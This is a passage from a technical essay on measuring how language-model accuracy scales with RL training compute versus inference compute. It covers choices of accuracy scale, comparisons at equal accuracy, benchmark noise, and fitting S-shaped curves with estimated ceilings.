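where E∞ is an error rate that no amount of compute removes. Log-error rises in a straight line against log compute only if E∞ is zero. Otherwise it flattens, even while the avoidable part of the error keeps shrinking on schedule. The paper's own fits put the ceilings near 100 percent, within their uncertainty, but that won't hold for every test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* checked the errors models made on tests they had nearly mastered, and on most of those tests the majority of errors came from wrong labels or bad questions. If a model misses 4 percent of a test and three of those four points are the test's fault, halving its genuine errors adds 0.13 to its log-error instead of 0.69.

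A more careful method is to estimate the ceiling from the data. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does this for RL compute, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits both a floor and a ceiling against pre-training compute. The estimate can be unreliable when the scores stop well below the ceiling.

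### Whether any scale measures ability

Even with a perfect answer key, unlimited tries and a known ceiling, accuracy data would not show which scale measures ability. *Some Latent Trait Models*, a 1968 textbook chapter on test theory, points out that an analyst may give groups with different accuracy on a test item any ability scores that keep them in order, as long as the analyst draws the item's curve of accuracy against ability to match. For example, groups that get the item right 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time could be scored 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 10. The shape of the curve for a single item is therefore a matter of definition, and once the analyst has fixed it, the curves for all other items are matters of fact.

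An analyst can also rescale ability for a whole test, provided they change all the curves together. If the chance of success at ability θ is F(θ), the analyst can replace θ with ψ = g(θ), for any increasing function g, and write the chance as F(g⁻¹(ψ)) without changing any prediction.

*The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (Lord, 1974) examines six sets of test data in which harder items tended to have steeper curves. Lord considered this pattern a nuisance and removed it by stretching the ability scale. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) reproduces a formula from Lord's work for this kind of stretching. Under that formula, one-unit increases from −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale become increases of roughly 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 on the new one. The old and new scales fit the data equally well, and Lord saw no firm basis for preferring either.

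*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) both raise this objection in discussing AI tests. It applies to Ord's comparison because the RL and inference gains cover different ranges of scores, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much ability a point represents in each range.

Ballou thinks the objection goes too far, because the results of many test-takers on many items contain more information than a ranking. Suppose a weak model A solves an easy problem as often as a stronger model B solves a hard one. The increase in ability from A to B then offsets the increase in difficulty between the problems. If the same is true of two much stronger models, C and D, on the same two problems, it makes sense to say that the gap between C and D equals the gap between A and B. An analyst can chain such comparisons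 into a scale. If every pair of problems gives the same scale, only its zero point and unit are left to choose, and any other rescaling would break the equalities. Measurement theorists call data with this property a conjoint additive structure. When the simple logistic model is correct, the scale is the log-odds scale for individual problems.

Ballou doubts that real tests meet this condition exactly. Each pupil answers each item only once, so violations are hard to detect, and test makers discard items that don't fit their chosen statistical model. AI evaluators, by contrast, can give the same model the same problem a thousand times and measure its success rate directly.

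A scale that passes every check may still measure something other than what the analyst cares about. In Ballou's example, a firm rotates workers among machines and records the output of each pair. A measurement theorist finds that the data form a conjoint additive structure and gives each worker a score. An engineer with a stopwatch then finds that output is the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. The theorist's score is the logarithm of the worker's share. For workers who are busy 40, 60 and 90 percent of the time, the theorist's scores are equally spaced, while the engineer's differ by 20 and 30 points. Both scales are sound, and the firm has to choose the one that suits its purpose.

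Some researchers prefer to measure ability in bits of information. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) shows how to convert the ability scale of any fitted model into bits, with a true zero, so that results from very different models can be compared. *Artificiality's First Exam* also favours bits. Using bits removes the arbitrary stretching of the scale only if one accepts that equal amounts of information are equal amounts of progress.

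### The case for each scale

The case for log-odds depends on the logistic model of test items. If the model is right, a fixed gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of solving each problem, whatever its difficulty, and log-odds is the only scale with this property, up to a change of zero or unit.

One consequence, which Ballou finds hard to accept, is that raising the chance of success from 10 to 90 percent takes the same gain in ability on a very hard problem as on a very easy one. Anyone who thinks of ability in terms of the time or teaching needed to acquire it will expect the hard problem to require a larger gain. On one American reading test from 1981, scaled with an item response model, the average gain was 91 points between first and second grade and only 5 between eleventh and twelfth. Pupils may learn that much less in the later grades, but the scale may also be compressing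 progress at the top.

There is little evidence that log-odds suit whole AI benchmarks better than plain percentages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 179 models a single ability number and uses it to explain 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. A logistic curve explains 86.4 percent of the variation in scores, and a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent explains 86.8 percent. Training curves are also inconclusive. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits accuracy against RL compute with a straight line on a logarithmic axis and with an S-curve, and the two are often almost indistinguishable over the range of the fit.

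Log-error has a different justification, which is that users have to deal with a model's mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right scale depends on what users value. Jobs with many steps show why halving the error rate might be the natural unit. If a model has a 1 percent chance of failing at each step, and one failure ruins the job, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.5 percent, it has an even chance of completing 138. Each halving of the error rate doubles the number of steps the model can complete at the same odds.

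But if a user pays a fixed sum to correct each mistake, the right measure is the plain error rate or, equivalently, accuracy in percentage points. Cutting errors from 10 percent to 5 saves that user five times as much as cutting them from 2 percent to 1, although log-error counts the two as equal. The argument for log-error is weaker still on AIME, because mistakes in a mathematics competition have no financial cost.

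Fogelson and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect log-error to rise steadily with training compute. Suppose an answer has T tokens and the model gets each one right, independently, with probability e^−L, where L is the avoidable part of its prediction loss. Accuracy is then e^−LT, and the error rate is approximately LT when it is small. Since L falls as a power of pre-training compute, log-error rises linearly with log compute. With typical figures for pre-training, halving the error takes about 90 times more compute. The derivation fits reasoning models poorly because they can correct a wrong step, so one bad token needn't make the answer wrong. The approximation also fails at low scores, where log-error and log-odds disagree most.

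Education researchers have faced this uncertainty for decades. According to *Between Ordinal and Interval Educational Score Scales*, a talk abstract from the Harvard Applied Statistics Workshop, they use methods that depend only on the order of scores, hope that their results are robust, or repeat the analysis on alternative scales. Relying on that hope is risky, as Gilbert, Soland and Domingue (2025) show in *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Test Scoring Decisions*. They scored the same tests in several ways and used each set of scores to rank teachers and schools by how much their pupils had learned. The scores were highly correlated, yet the percentile ranks varied by more than 20 points on average. It is therefore worth measuring the twofold gap between the RL and inference slopes in log-odds and log-error as well as in percentage points. If the gap is about as large on all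 three scales, the choice among them can't have produced it.

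## Comparing compute at equal accuracy

An analyst can avoid choosing between accuracy scales by comparing the RL and inference compute needed to reach the same accuracy. The result is the same on every scale because any stretching of the scale affects both curves equally.

### Why the scale cancels out

Let R(x) be accuracy as a function of x, the base-10 logarithm of RL compute, and let I(y) be accuracy as a function of y, the logarithm of inference compute. Now replace accuracy p with a new score g(p), where g is any smooth function that always rises. Log-odds and log-error are both examples. By the chain rule, the new slopes are

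RL slope = g′(R) × R′(x),

inference slope = g′(I) × I′(y).

If the analyst measures both slopes where R and I equal the same accuracy p, both contain the factor g′(p), which cancels, so the ratio of the slopes is I′/R′ for any g. If the analyst measures the inference slope at accuracy p and the RL slope at a different accuracy q, the ratio is also multiplied by g′(p)/g′(q). This factor depends on the scale and accounts for all of the distortion.

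A second version of the result needs no calculus. Suppose the RL curve reaches 40 percent accuracy at x₁ and 70 percent at x₂. A new scale relabels those two accuracies but doesn't change x₁ or x₂, so the climb takes x₂ − x₁ orders of magnitude of compute on every scale. The same holds for the inference curve, so the exchange rate between RL and inference compute for a climb between two fixed accuracies doesn't depend on the scale either.

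Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 20 to 50 percent with 10x more inference compute, and from 50 to 80 percent with another 10x. Each of those steps takes 100x more RL compute. Suppose also that both curves are straight lines in log-odds. The table gives the inference slope divided by the RL slope.

| Where the analyst measures | Percentage points | Log-odds | Log-error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
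| Both at 80% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Inference at 50%, RL at 80% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Inference at 80%, RL at 50% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The ratio is 2 on every scale when the accuracies are equal, but it ranges from 1.25 to 3.2 when they differ, even though the curves are the same. Log-odds gives the right answer in the last two rows only because the example's curves are straight on that scale, and real curves may not be.

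Comparing compute at equal accuracy also cancels the effect of an uneven spread of problem difficulties, provided RL and inference compute raise the same underlying ability. On the clustered test described earlier, the same gain in ability adds far more points at some ability levels than at others, but this applies to both curves.

The result doesn't guarantee that the ratio is the same at every accuracy. It could be 2 at 40 percent and 1.5 at 80 percent. Ord's main conclusion compares 100x more inference compute with 10,000x more RL compute for the same rise in accuracy, and this form of comparison doesn't depend on the accuracy scale. But Ord got the 10,000x figure by extending a straight line, and a line that is straight in percentage points would bend on another scale.

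### Removable interactions

Psychologists have argued about this problem since the 1970s. They say two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Ord claims an interaction in this sense, in which the effect of 100x more compute depends on whether it is used for RL or inference.

In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment with two learning conditions and tests after 5 and 20 seconds. Recall drops further in the second condition, but this doesn't show that people forget faster there. Psychologists care about recall because it reflects the quality of the information in memory, and they don't know how the two are related. Loftus drew four possible curves relating them, and on each one better information means better recall. On two of the curves, people forget faster in the second condition. On the third they forget equally fast in both,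 and on the fourth they forget more slowly in the second.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if some increasing rescaling makes it disappear. They illustrate the effect of rescaling with a 100 km drive. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

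A rescaling can't remove an interaction in which two conditions swap places, because an increasing function keeps scores in the same order. The o1 plots contain such a swap. At the low end of the plotted ranges, the RL score is higher than the inference score (33 against 20 percent), and at the high end it is lower (66 against 80). The whole RL gain lies inside the inference gain:

g(80) − g(20) = [g(66) − g(33)] + [g(33) − g(20)] + [g(80) − g(66)].

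The last two brackets are positive for any increasing g, so from these starting points, 100x more inference compute raises the score more than 100x more RL compute on every scale. Rescaling therefore can't reverse the direction of Ord's result, but it can change the factor of two. A scale that squeezes the ranges from 20 to 33 and from 66 to 80 brings the ratio of the two gains close to 1, and a scale that stretches them can make it arbitrarily large.

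Most published interactions are less secure. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, and only four were clearly impossible to remove. They also gave made-up results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognised a removable interaction as removable.

Some removable interactions can still be interpreted if an analyst knows roughly how the scale bends. Suppose it only flattens towards the top, and one method raises a score from 80 to 90 percent while another raises it from 50 to 58. The first method gained more points, and each point represents more ability in that range, so its true gain is also larger. Loftus points out that knowing the scale is an S-curve isn't enough to draw this conclusion, because an S-curve bends both ways. The analyst would also have to know that all the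 scores lie in its upper half.

A larger experiment can reveal interactions that no rescaling removes even when no conditions swap places. Suppose a developer tests three models, trained with little, medium and heavy RL, and lets each think for a short, medium and long time. If RL and thinking time make separate contributions that add up on some scale, then

- heavy RL + medium thinking > medium RL + long thinking, and
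- medium RL + short thinking > little RL + medium thinking

together imply that heavy RL with short thinking beats little RL with long thinking. (Add the two inequalities and cancel what appears on both sides.) Measurement theorists call this condition double cancellation. In an example from Loftus, the two scores in the final comparison are 50 and 55 percent, the wrong way round, so no rescaling can make the two factors add up. OpenAI's o1 plots can't support this test, because each varies only one kind of compute.

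Psychologists also developed the equal-accuracy comparison in a dispute about forgetting. In 1983, Slamecka and McElree taught people verbal material to two levels of proficiency and tested them over five days. The gap between the groups' scores stayed about the same, so they concluded that learning something better doesn't change how fast people forget it. Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, instead compared how long each group took to fall from one score to another, and by this measure better learning does slow forgetting. In data from a 1929 study, people who had practised less took 3.0 days to drop from 4.65 remembered items to 2.05, while people who had practised more took 4.1 days.

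Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, explains that rescaling moves the points on a chart up or down but never sideways, so it can't affect horizontal distances. Wixted adds that the two sides of the debate about forgetting weren't really contradicting each other, since they had measured different things and called both the rate of forgetting. Likewise, the accuracy gained per order of magnitude of compute is a different measure from the orders of magnitude needed for a given gain.

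Loftus had to assume that equal scores mean equal states of memory, an assumption that may fail for AI models. People who learn a list by picturing the words may remember as many as people who learn it by repetition, but in different ways. Similarly, a model with more RL and a model with more thinking time could both score 60 percent on AIME by solving different problems. The exchange rate would still be correct for AIME, but it could be quite different on another test.

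Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend matching performance where possible. To compare forgetting in old and young people, a researcher first finds how much study time each person needs to recall half a list after an hour, then varies the delay. A developer could similarly choose an RL checkpoint (a saved version of the model from partway through training) and a thinking budget that give the same accuracy, then increase RL from that checkpoint and thinking time from that budget.

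### Wasted compute and shallower slopes

A method can be very wasteful without having a shallower slope. Suppose one method always needs 50 times as much compute as another to reach the same accuracy. Its curve lies 1.7 orders of magnitude to the right, since log₁₀(50) is about 1.7. But the slopes are equal at any given accuracy, so ten times more compute from that point brings the same gain with either method. The wasteful method's slope is shallower only if the ratio between their compute needs grows as compute grows.

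This distinction came up when Ord published the argument. Ord had linked RL's poor scaling to how little a model learns from each answer, with RL providing less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. A commenter objected that a constant penalty, even one of 10,000x, only shifts the curve sideways. Ord agreed that a shift can't explain a different slope, and the two worked out a better explanation based on the length of answers.

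During the training of DeepSeek R1, the average answer grew roughly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the length of an answer is proportional to n, the number of training steps so far, then total compute is roughly proportional to n², and 100x more compute pays for only 10x more steps. In logarithms,

log n = ½ × log(compute) + constant.

If accuracy rises linearly with log n and answer length grows as n^k, the slope of accuracy against log compute is the slope for fixed-length answers divided by k + 1. When length grows in proportion to n (k = 1), the slope is halved.

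This gives the factor of two exactly, but Ord acknowledged that it rests on some large assumptions, including that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps and that the inference slope happens to equal the slope RL would have with answers of a fixed length. If the explanation is right, a developer could get a steeper RL curve by limiting the growth of answers during training.

### Noise near the ceiling

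Comparing compute at equal accuracy removes the problem of scale but makes noise more important. As Loftus noted, where a curve is nearly flat, a small vertical error becomes a large horizontal one. The conversion is

error in orders of magnitude = error in points / slope in points per order of magnitude.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score when a model answers each of n problems once:

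standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 30 problems and 90 percent accuracy, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points. If accuracy rises 15 points per order of magnitude of compute, this error corresponds to 0.37 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.3 in compute. If accuracy rises only 5 points per order of magnitude, it corresponds to 1.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 12.

The next table applies the conversion to the RL curve from the earlier example, which takes 10,000x more compute to go from 20 to 80 percent.

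| Accuracy | Standard error, in points | Slope, in points per order of magnitude | Standard error, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1 | 17.3 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 11.1 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| 98% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Accuracy scores give less precise estimates of compute as they approach a benchmark's ceiling. The error in percentage points shrinks, but the slope of accuracy against compute shrinks faster, so the remaining error corresponds to a wider range of compute.

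The formula is also unreliable for small tests. For a model that solves 27 of 30 problems, it gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 79 to 101 percent, though no score can exceed 100. For a perfect score, it gives no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100 percent. For 27 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 74 to 97 percent. On the example's RL curve, reaching 97 percent takes more than 1,000 times as much compute as reaching 74 percent.

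Evaluators can reduce some of this noise by having the model answer each problem several times. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (variance of success rates across problems + average variance between answers / K) / n,

where K is the number of answers per problem. More answers shrink only the second part. If the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the standard error on 30 problems is 9.1 points with one answer each and 5.9 with eight. It never falls below 5.3, however many answers the model gives.

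In published results, the second part shrinks as the number of answers per problem increases. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that scores on small tests varied by 5 to 15 points between single runs. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) found a standard deviation of 2.0 points on AIME 2024 with eight answers per problem. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32 answers. Four times as many answers should halve the standard deviation, and these figures are consistent with that, although they come from different models.

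The remaining variation comes from the choice of problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that researchers can ignore it if they care only about those particular problems, but not if they want to measure mathematical ability in general. Wang also warns that a smooth training curve is weak evidence of reliability, because every point on it comes from the same problems and a lucky choice of problems doesn't make the curve jagged.

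Using the same problems helps with comparisons, since an easy set raises both scores. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50 percent must differ by 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required gap to 2 to 4 points.

Repeated answers also can't show whether a second training run would give the same result, as *Projected Distillation* (2026) notes. Every point on an RL curve drawn from one run's checkpoints has this uncertainty. It may be small. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three runs of its own training method. Frontier RL runs are far larger and more expensive, so developers have good reason not to repeat them just to measure the spread.

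### When extra thinking stops helping

An exchange rate between RL and inference compute exists only at accuracies that both curves reach. Suppose a model levels off at 80 percent however much inference compute it uses, while more RL would take it to 85 percent. No amount of inference compute can match that RL. As accuracy approaches 80 percent from below, the exchange rate shifts sharply in RL's favour because the slope of the inference curve approaches zero.

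The strongest objection to Ord's argument concerns this plateau. Commenters in the same discussion argued that GPT-5 with a huge amount of thinking time is much better than GPT-4 with a huge amount, so the two don't level off at the same score. On this view, it makes little sense to judge RL by gains that an existing model could get by thinking longer, because developers do RL to reach levels that the existing model can't reach however long it thinks.

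Ord replied that RL does make more inference useful, and that most of its benefit comes from this. In an earlier analysis of the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, Ord had found that RL brought some improvement with answers of the same length. The improvement was much larger when the model used answers about 30 times longer, which RL had enabled it to use well. Those longer answers still add to the cost of every question.

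The commenter answered that models able to do longer and more complex tasks are worth more, so users will pay for the extra thinking. Ord doubted that this would have much effect on ordinary consumers, many of whom pay around a dollar a day. Ord thought most people would pay at most about ten dollars a day in the near future, which would allow only a tenfold increase in inference per question at current prices. Ord was less sure about industrial uses such as programming, where customers might pay much more.

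Ord's reply concerns who pays and how often, and doesn't answer the objection about the plateau. The 10,000x figure measures RL as a substitute for longer thinking, so it can't capture the value of RL that makes longer thinking useful. Measuring that value would require a separate inference curve for each of several RL checkpoints, extended until the curves level off.

Noise could explain a difference between those plateaus, but rescaling couldn't, because no increasing function turns a gain of zero into a positive one. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on one of the gains being exactly zero, which is hard to establish from data. On a 30-problem test, a true plateau would be very hard to distinguish from a curve that still rises by a point or two per order of magnitude.

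## Fitting S-shaped curves and estimating the ceiling

Researchers can estimate where scores will plateau by fitting a curve to the scores they have, with the level at which the curve flattens as one of the fitted parameters. The largest study to do this for RL compute is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which a team working mostly at Meta published in October 2025.

### The equation

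The team fits scores with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R is the score after C units of RL compute. R₀ is the score before RL begins, and A is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain from R₀ to A. B sets how quickly the curve climbs. Going from a tenth of the total gain to nine-tenths takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81x if B is 1 and 9x if B is 2.

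For example, suppose R₀ is 20 percent, A is 60 percent, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). The model then scores 40 percent after 1,000 GPU-hours, 50 percent after 3,000 and 56 percent after 9,000.

The equation becomes a straight line after some rearranging. The points gained so far and the points still to come are

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

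A − R = (A − R₀) × (C_mid / C)^B / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Dividing the first by the second cancels nearly everything, and taking logarithms gives the line:

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)^B,

ln((R − R₀) / (A − R)) = B ln(C / C_mid).

Each doubling of compute multiplies the ratio of points gained to points remaining by 2^B. In the example, 3,000 GPU-hours is 3 times C_mid, and the ratio at that point is 30 to 10, which is also 3.

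If R₀ is 0 and A is 1, the left side is ln(R / (1 − R)), the log-odds of R. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds is therefore equivalent to fitting this curve with the floor fixed at 0 and the ceiling at 100 percent.

B is not the slope on an ordinary accuracy chart. If q is the share of the total gain that the model has made so far,

points per order of magnitude = 2.3 × B × (A − R₀) × q(1 − q).

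In the example, the slope is 23 points per order of magnitude at the midpoint and 8 points when the model has made 90% of its total gain. Two training methods with the same B can have different slopes at the same fraction of their total gain if their ceilings differ.

### The 100,000 GPU-hour run

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 math problems. The team held out 1,000 of these problems from training. Every 100 training steps, it had the model answer each held-out problem 16 times and recorded the average share of correct answers. Individual experiments used up to 16,000 GPU-hours, except for one run that used 100,000.

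The team used the long run to test whether the first half of a curve can predict the second half. They fitted two kinds of curve to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. The power law that researchers usually use for pre-training, R = A − D / C^B, where D is a constant, gave an asymptote of 100 percent. The S-curve gave 64.5 percent, and the run did level off near 65. The power law's asymptote was also unstable, falling from 100 to 74 percent when the team left out the scores before 5,000 GPU-hours, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5.

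The power law probably failed because the fitted data began too early. Against log compute, a power law of this kind is steepest at the start and then flattens, whereas the S-curve gets steeper until C_mid, which was about 10,900 GPU-hours in this run. More than half of the fitted range, on a logarithmic axis, lies before that point. A power law can best approximate a steepening curve with a nearly straight line, which requires a very distant ceiling. Far above the midpoint, the S-curve's remaining shortfall A − R shrinks in proportion to C^−B, as the power law's does, so the two formulas become nearly the same. The team found that the power law recovered the right asymptote when fitted only to later data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

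This is good evidence for the S-curve over the power law, but it was not a hard test of forecasting, because the data used for each fit already included the bend. According to the fitted curve, the run had made 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would make 98 percent by 100,000, so the second half could add at most about 3 points. The team fitted the shorter runs up to 8,000 GPU-hours, when the standard run had already made about 90 percent of its gain, and predicted the scores up to 16,000.

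The team also searched only values of A from 45 to 80 percent, in steps of half a point. They combined each with many values of C_mid and kept the combination that fitted best. So the S-curve could not have matched the power law's asymptote of 100 percent. The estimate of 64.5 percent is well inside the range, so the limits probably didn't determine it. Fitting OpenAI's o3 chart, which reaches 88 percent, with the same procedure would require a wider range of A.

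To find out how much the estimates vary by chance, the team repeated a standard run three times. The values of A varied by up to 1.5 points either way, and the team adopted an error margin of 2 points. This margin covers differences between repeated runs that have already flattened, but not the much larger error that can arise when a run stops early.

### Ceilings that depend on the training method

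The estimated ceiling differs between training set-ups even when the test problems stay the same. The table gives the fitted values for four set-ups. The standard run uses the 8-billion-parameter model, 768 answers per training step and answers of up to about 14,000 tokens. Each of the other runs changes one of these settings. Scout is a larger Meta model.

| Run | A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
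| Standard | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 2,048 prompts per step (the 100,000-hour run) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the run took more than four times as long to reach its midpoint. An early comparison could therefore be misleading. If both runs started at 30 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the fitted curves would put the run with short answers about 14 points ahead after 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other would overtake it only after about 35,000. The difference in ceilings is larger than the 2-point margin of error, but two errors of that size in opposite directions could produce it.

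Token caps can make RL seem to stop working earlier than it does. Here, a developer who trained only with the shorter limit would see the curve flatten at 61 percent.

Details with no obvious connection to mathematical ability can affect the fitted ceiling even more. In an early version of the method, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model with ScaleRL, the team's finished method. A fitted ceiling is therefore a forecast for a particular model, set of training problems and training method.

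The estimated ceiling also assumes that training will stay stable. One of the rival methods the team tested, modelled on DeepSeek's, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more of its answers hit the length limit. The fitted curve can only rise, so it can't describe a run whose scores start to fall.

The fits also don't give a ceiling for AIME, because the published asymptotes are all for the 1,000 held-out problems, which come from the same collection as the training problems. AIME 2024 scores rose steadily during the long run, but scores on outside tests don't always track scores on the held-out problems. In runs with few prompts per training step, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while scores on the held-out problems were still rising.

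### When the data stop before the bend

Estimating an asymptote is much harder when the scores haven't yet begun to flatten. Well below the midpoint, the equation reduces to

R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B.

Doubling A − R₀ and multiplying C_mid by 2^(1/B) leaves the right side unchanged. We therefore can't tell from early scores whether the ceiling is low and close or high and far away. Nearer the midpoint, a higher ceiling with a smaller B can also give almost the same scores.

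The three S-curves in the next table all start from R₀ = 20 percent and pass through the same scores at 1 and 10 units of compute.

| A | B | C_mid | Score at 1 | At 3 | At 10 | At 100 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 | 10 | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| 80% | 0.89 | 22 | 23.6% | 28.8% | 40.0% | 67.7% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 0.85 | 37 | 23.6% | 28.6% | 40.0% | 76.0% | 95.4% |

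Between 1 and 10 units of compute, the three curves are always less than one point apart. An AIME score can vary by about that much between repeated tests, even when the model answers every problem 32 times. At 100 units the highest and lowest curves are 20 points apart, and at 1,000 units they are 36 points apart. Data that stop at 10 units would therefore fit a ceiling of 60, 80 or 100 percent equally well.

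Extending a run to more compute helps far more than measuring scores more precisely. At 30 units the three curves give 50, 54 and 57 percent, so a run three times as long would rule out at least these combinations. Fixing A in advance also makes the other estimates steadier. To compare the efficiency of training methods with similar ceilings, the Meta team set A to the average for all of them and refitted the curves, because values of B are hard to compare when each goes with a different A. This works well for comparing methods, but the resulting B is only as reliable as the chosen ceiling. The same problem arises with OpenAI's charts, where the assumed ceiling can change the ratio between the RL and inference slopes.

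### A straight line or an S-curve

Cheng and colleagues tested the equation directly on AIME and other outside benchmarks, using Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy of the model with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. For each copy, they fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute to the scores from the first 200 training steps. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute, to see which fit better predicted the later scores.

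The reported R², the share of the variation in scores that a curve explains, is above 0.99 on average for both curves over the first 200 steps. This figure seems to refer to the average score across five tests, because the values for individual tests range from 0.845 to 0.987. On AIME 2024, the maths-only model has an R² of 0.981 for the S-curve and 0.982 for the straight line, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either.

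The later scores did distinguish the two curves, but the better curve differed between the two models. The maths-only model followed the straight line more closely. The model that had also trained on programming began to level off, and the S-curve better predicted its scores on AIME, the easier test MATH-500, a planning test and the average. For this model's AIME 2024 score, the straight line implies a gain of 6.6 points from doubling compute, while the S-curve's ceiling is less than half a point above the score at step 200. Adding about a tenth more training problems, all in programming, changed which curve made the better forecast.

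The fitted ceilings show that the first 200 steps revealed little about the long run. The table gives two estimates for each test, one with compute measured in GPU-hours and the other in training steps.

| Training | Test | Score at step 200 | A, using GPU-hours | A, using steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Maths | AIME 2025 | 25.2% | 26.2% | 25.9% |
| Maths | MATH-500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
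| Maths and code | AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Maths and code | AIME 2025 | 31.4% | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| Maths and code | LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

Changing the unit of compute moves the estimated ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by more than 10 points, even though the scores are identical. One estimated ceiling for AIME 2024 is lower than a score the model had already achieved. The two ceilings of 100 percent for MATH-500 are the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. The maths-only model's estimated ceiling on LiveCodeBench also hit that limit, and the midpoint of its curve was at more than a million GPU-hours, hundreds of times the compute at the end of the data. The fit can't locate the ceiling in cases like these.

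Even the ceilings that look plausible may be limits of the training method rather than the model. Cheng and colleagues also trained the same base model to imitate 40,000 solutions by a larger model. The resulting model scored 63 percent on AIME 2024, compared with the ceilings of 36 and 47 percent estimated for RL. RL may well have been levelling off in the second case, but the same base model could score much higher with different training.

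In straight-line fits to the AIME 2024 scores, the maths-only model gained 13 points per order of magnitude of GPU-hours, and the model that also trained on programming gained 22. Ord's RL slopes for o1 and o3, taken from OpenAI's charts, are both about 16 and fall between the two. The slopes were about 1.4 times as steep when plotted against training steps, because answers grew longer during training and each step took more GPU-hours. This supports the idea from Ord's discussion that growing answers flatten the RL curve, though the flattening here is smaller than the factor of two needed to explain o1's curve.

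### Why both curves fit

Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why such different curves fit the same data. In their account, a language model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. RL increases u, the probability of picking a strategy that works on the training problem. In the simplest case, u grows at a rate proportional to u²(1 − u)². Learning is slow when nearly all attempts fail, fastest when half succeed, and slow again when nearly all succeed.

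They prove that as u rises from a to b, some S-curve stays within a constant times (b − a)² of the model's test score. Some straight line in log compute does too, with a different constant. Halving the distance from a to b divides the largest possible error by about four but only roughly halves the gain in score, so the S-curve and the line are both accurate over a short enough stretch of training.

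How short is short enough depends on the case. The paper's main text gives error bounds below 1 percent when u rises by up to 30 percentage points. In a less favourable example in the appendix, where u rises from 65 to 95 percent, the bounds are 4.9 points for the S-curve and 1.75 points for the straight line. The proofs also assume a single training problem, a model that has stopped getting better at carrying out strategies, and training that helps on every test problem. Real RL runs don't exactly meet any of these assumptions.

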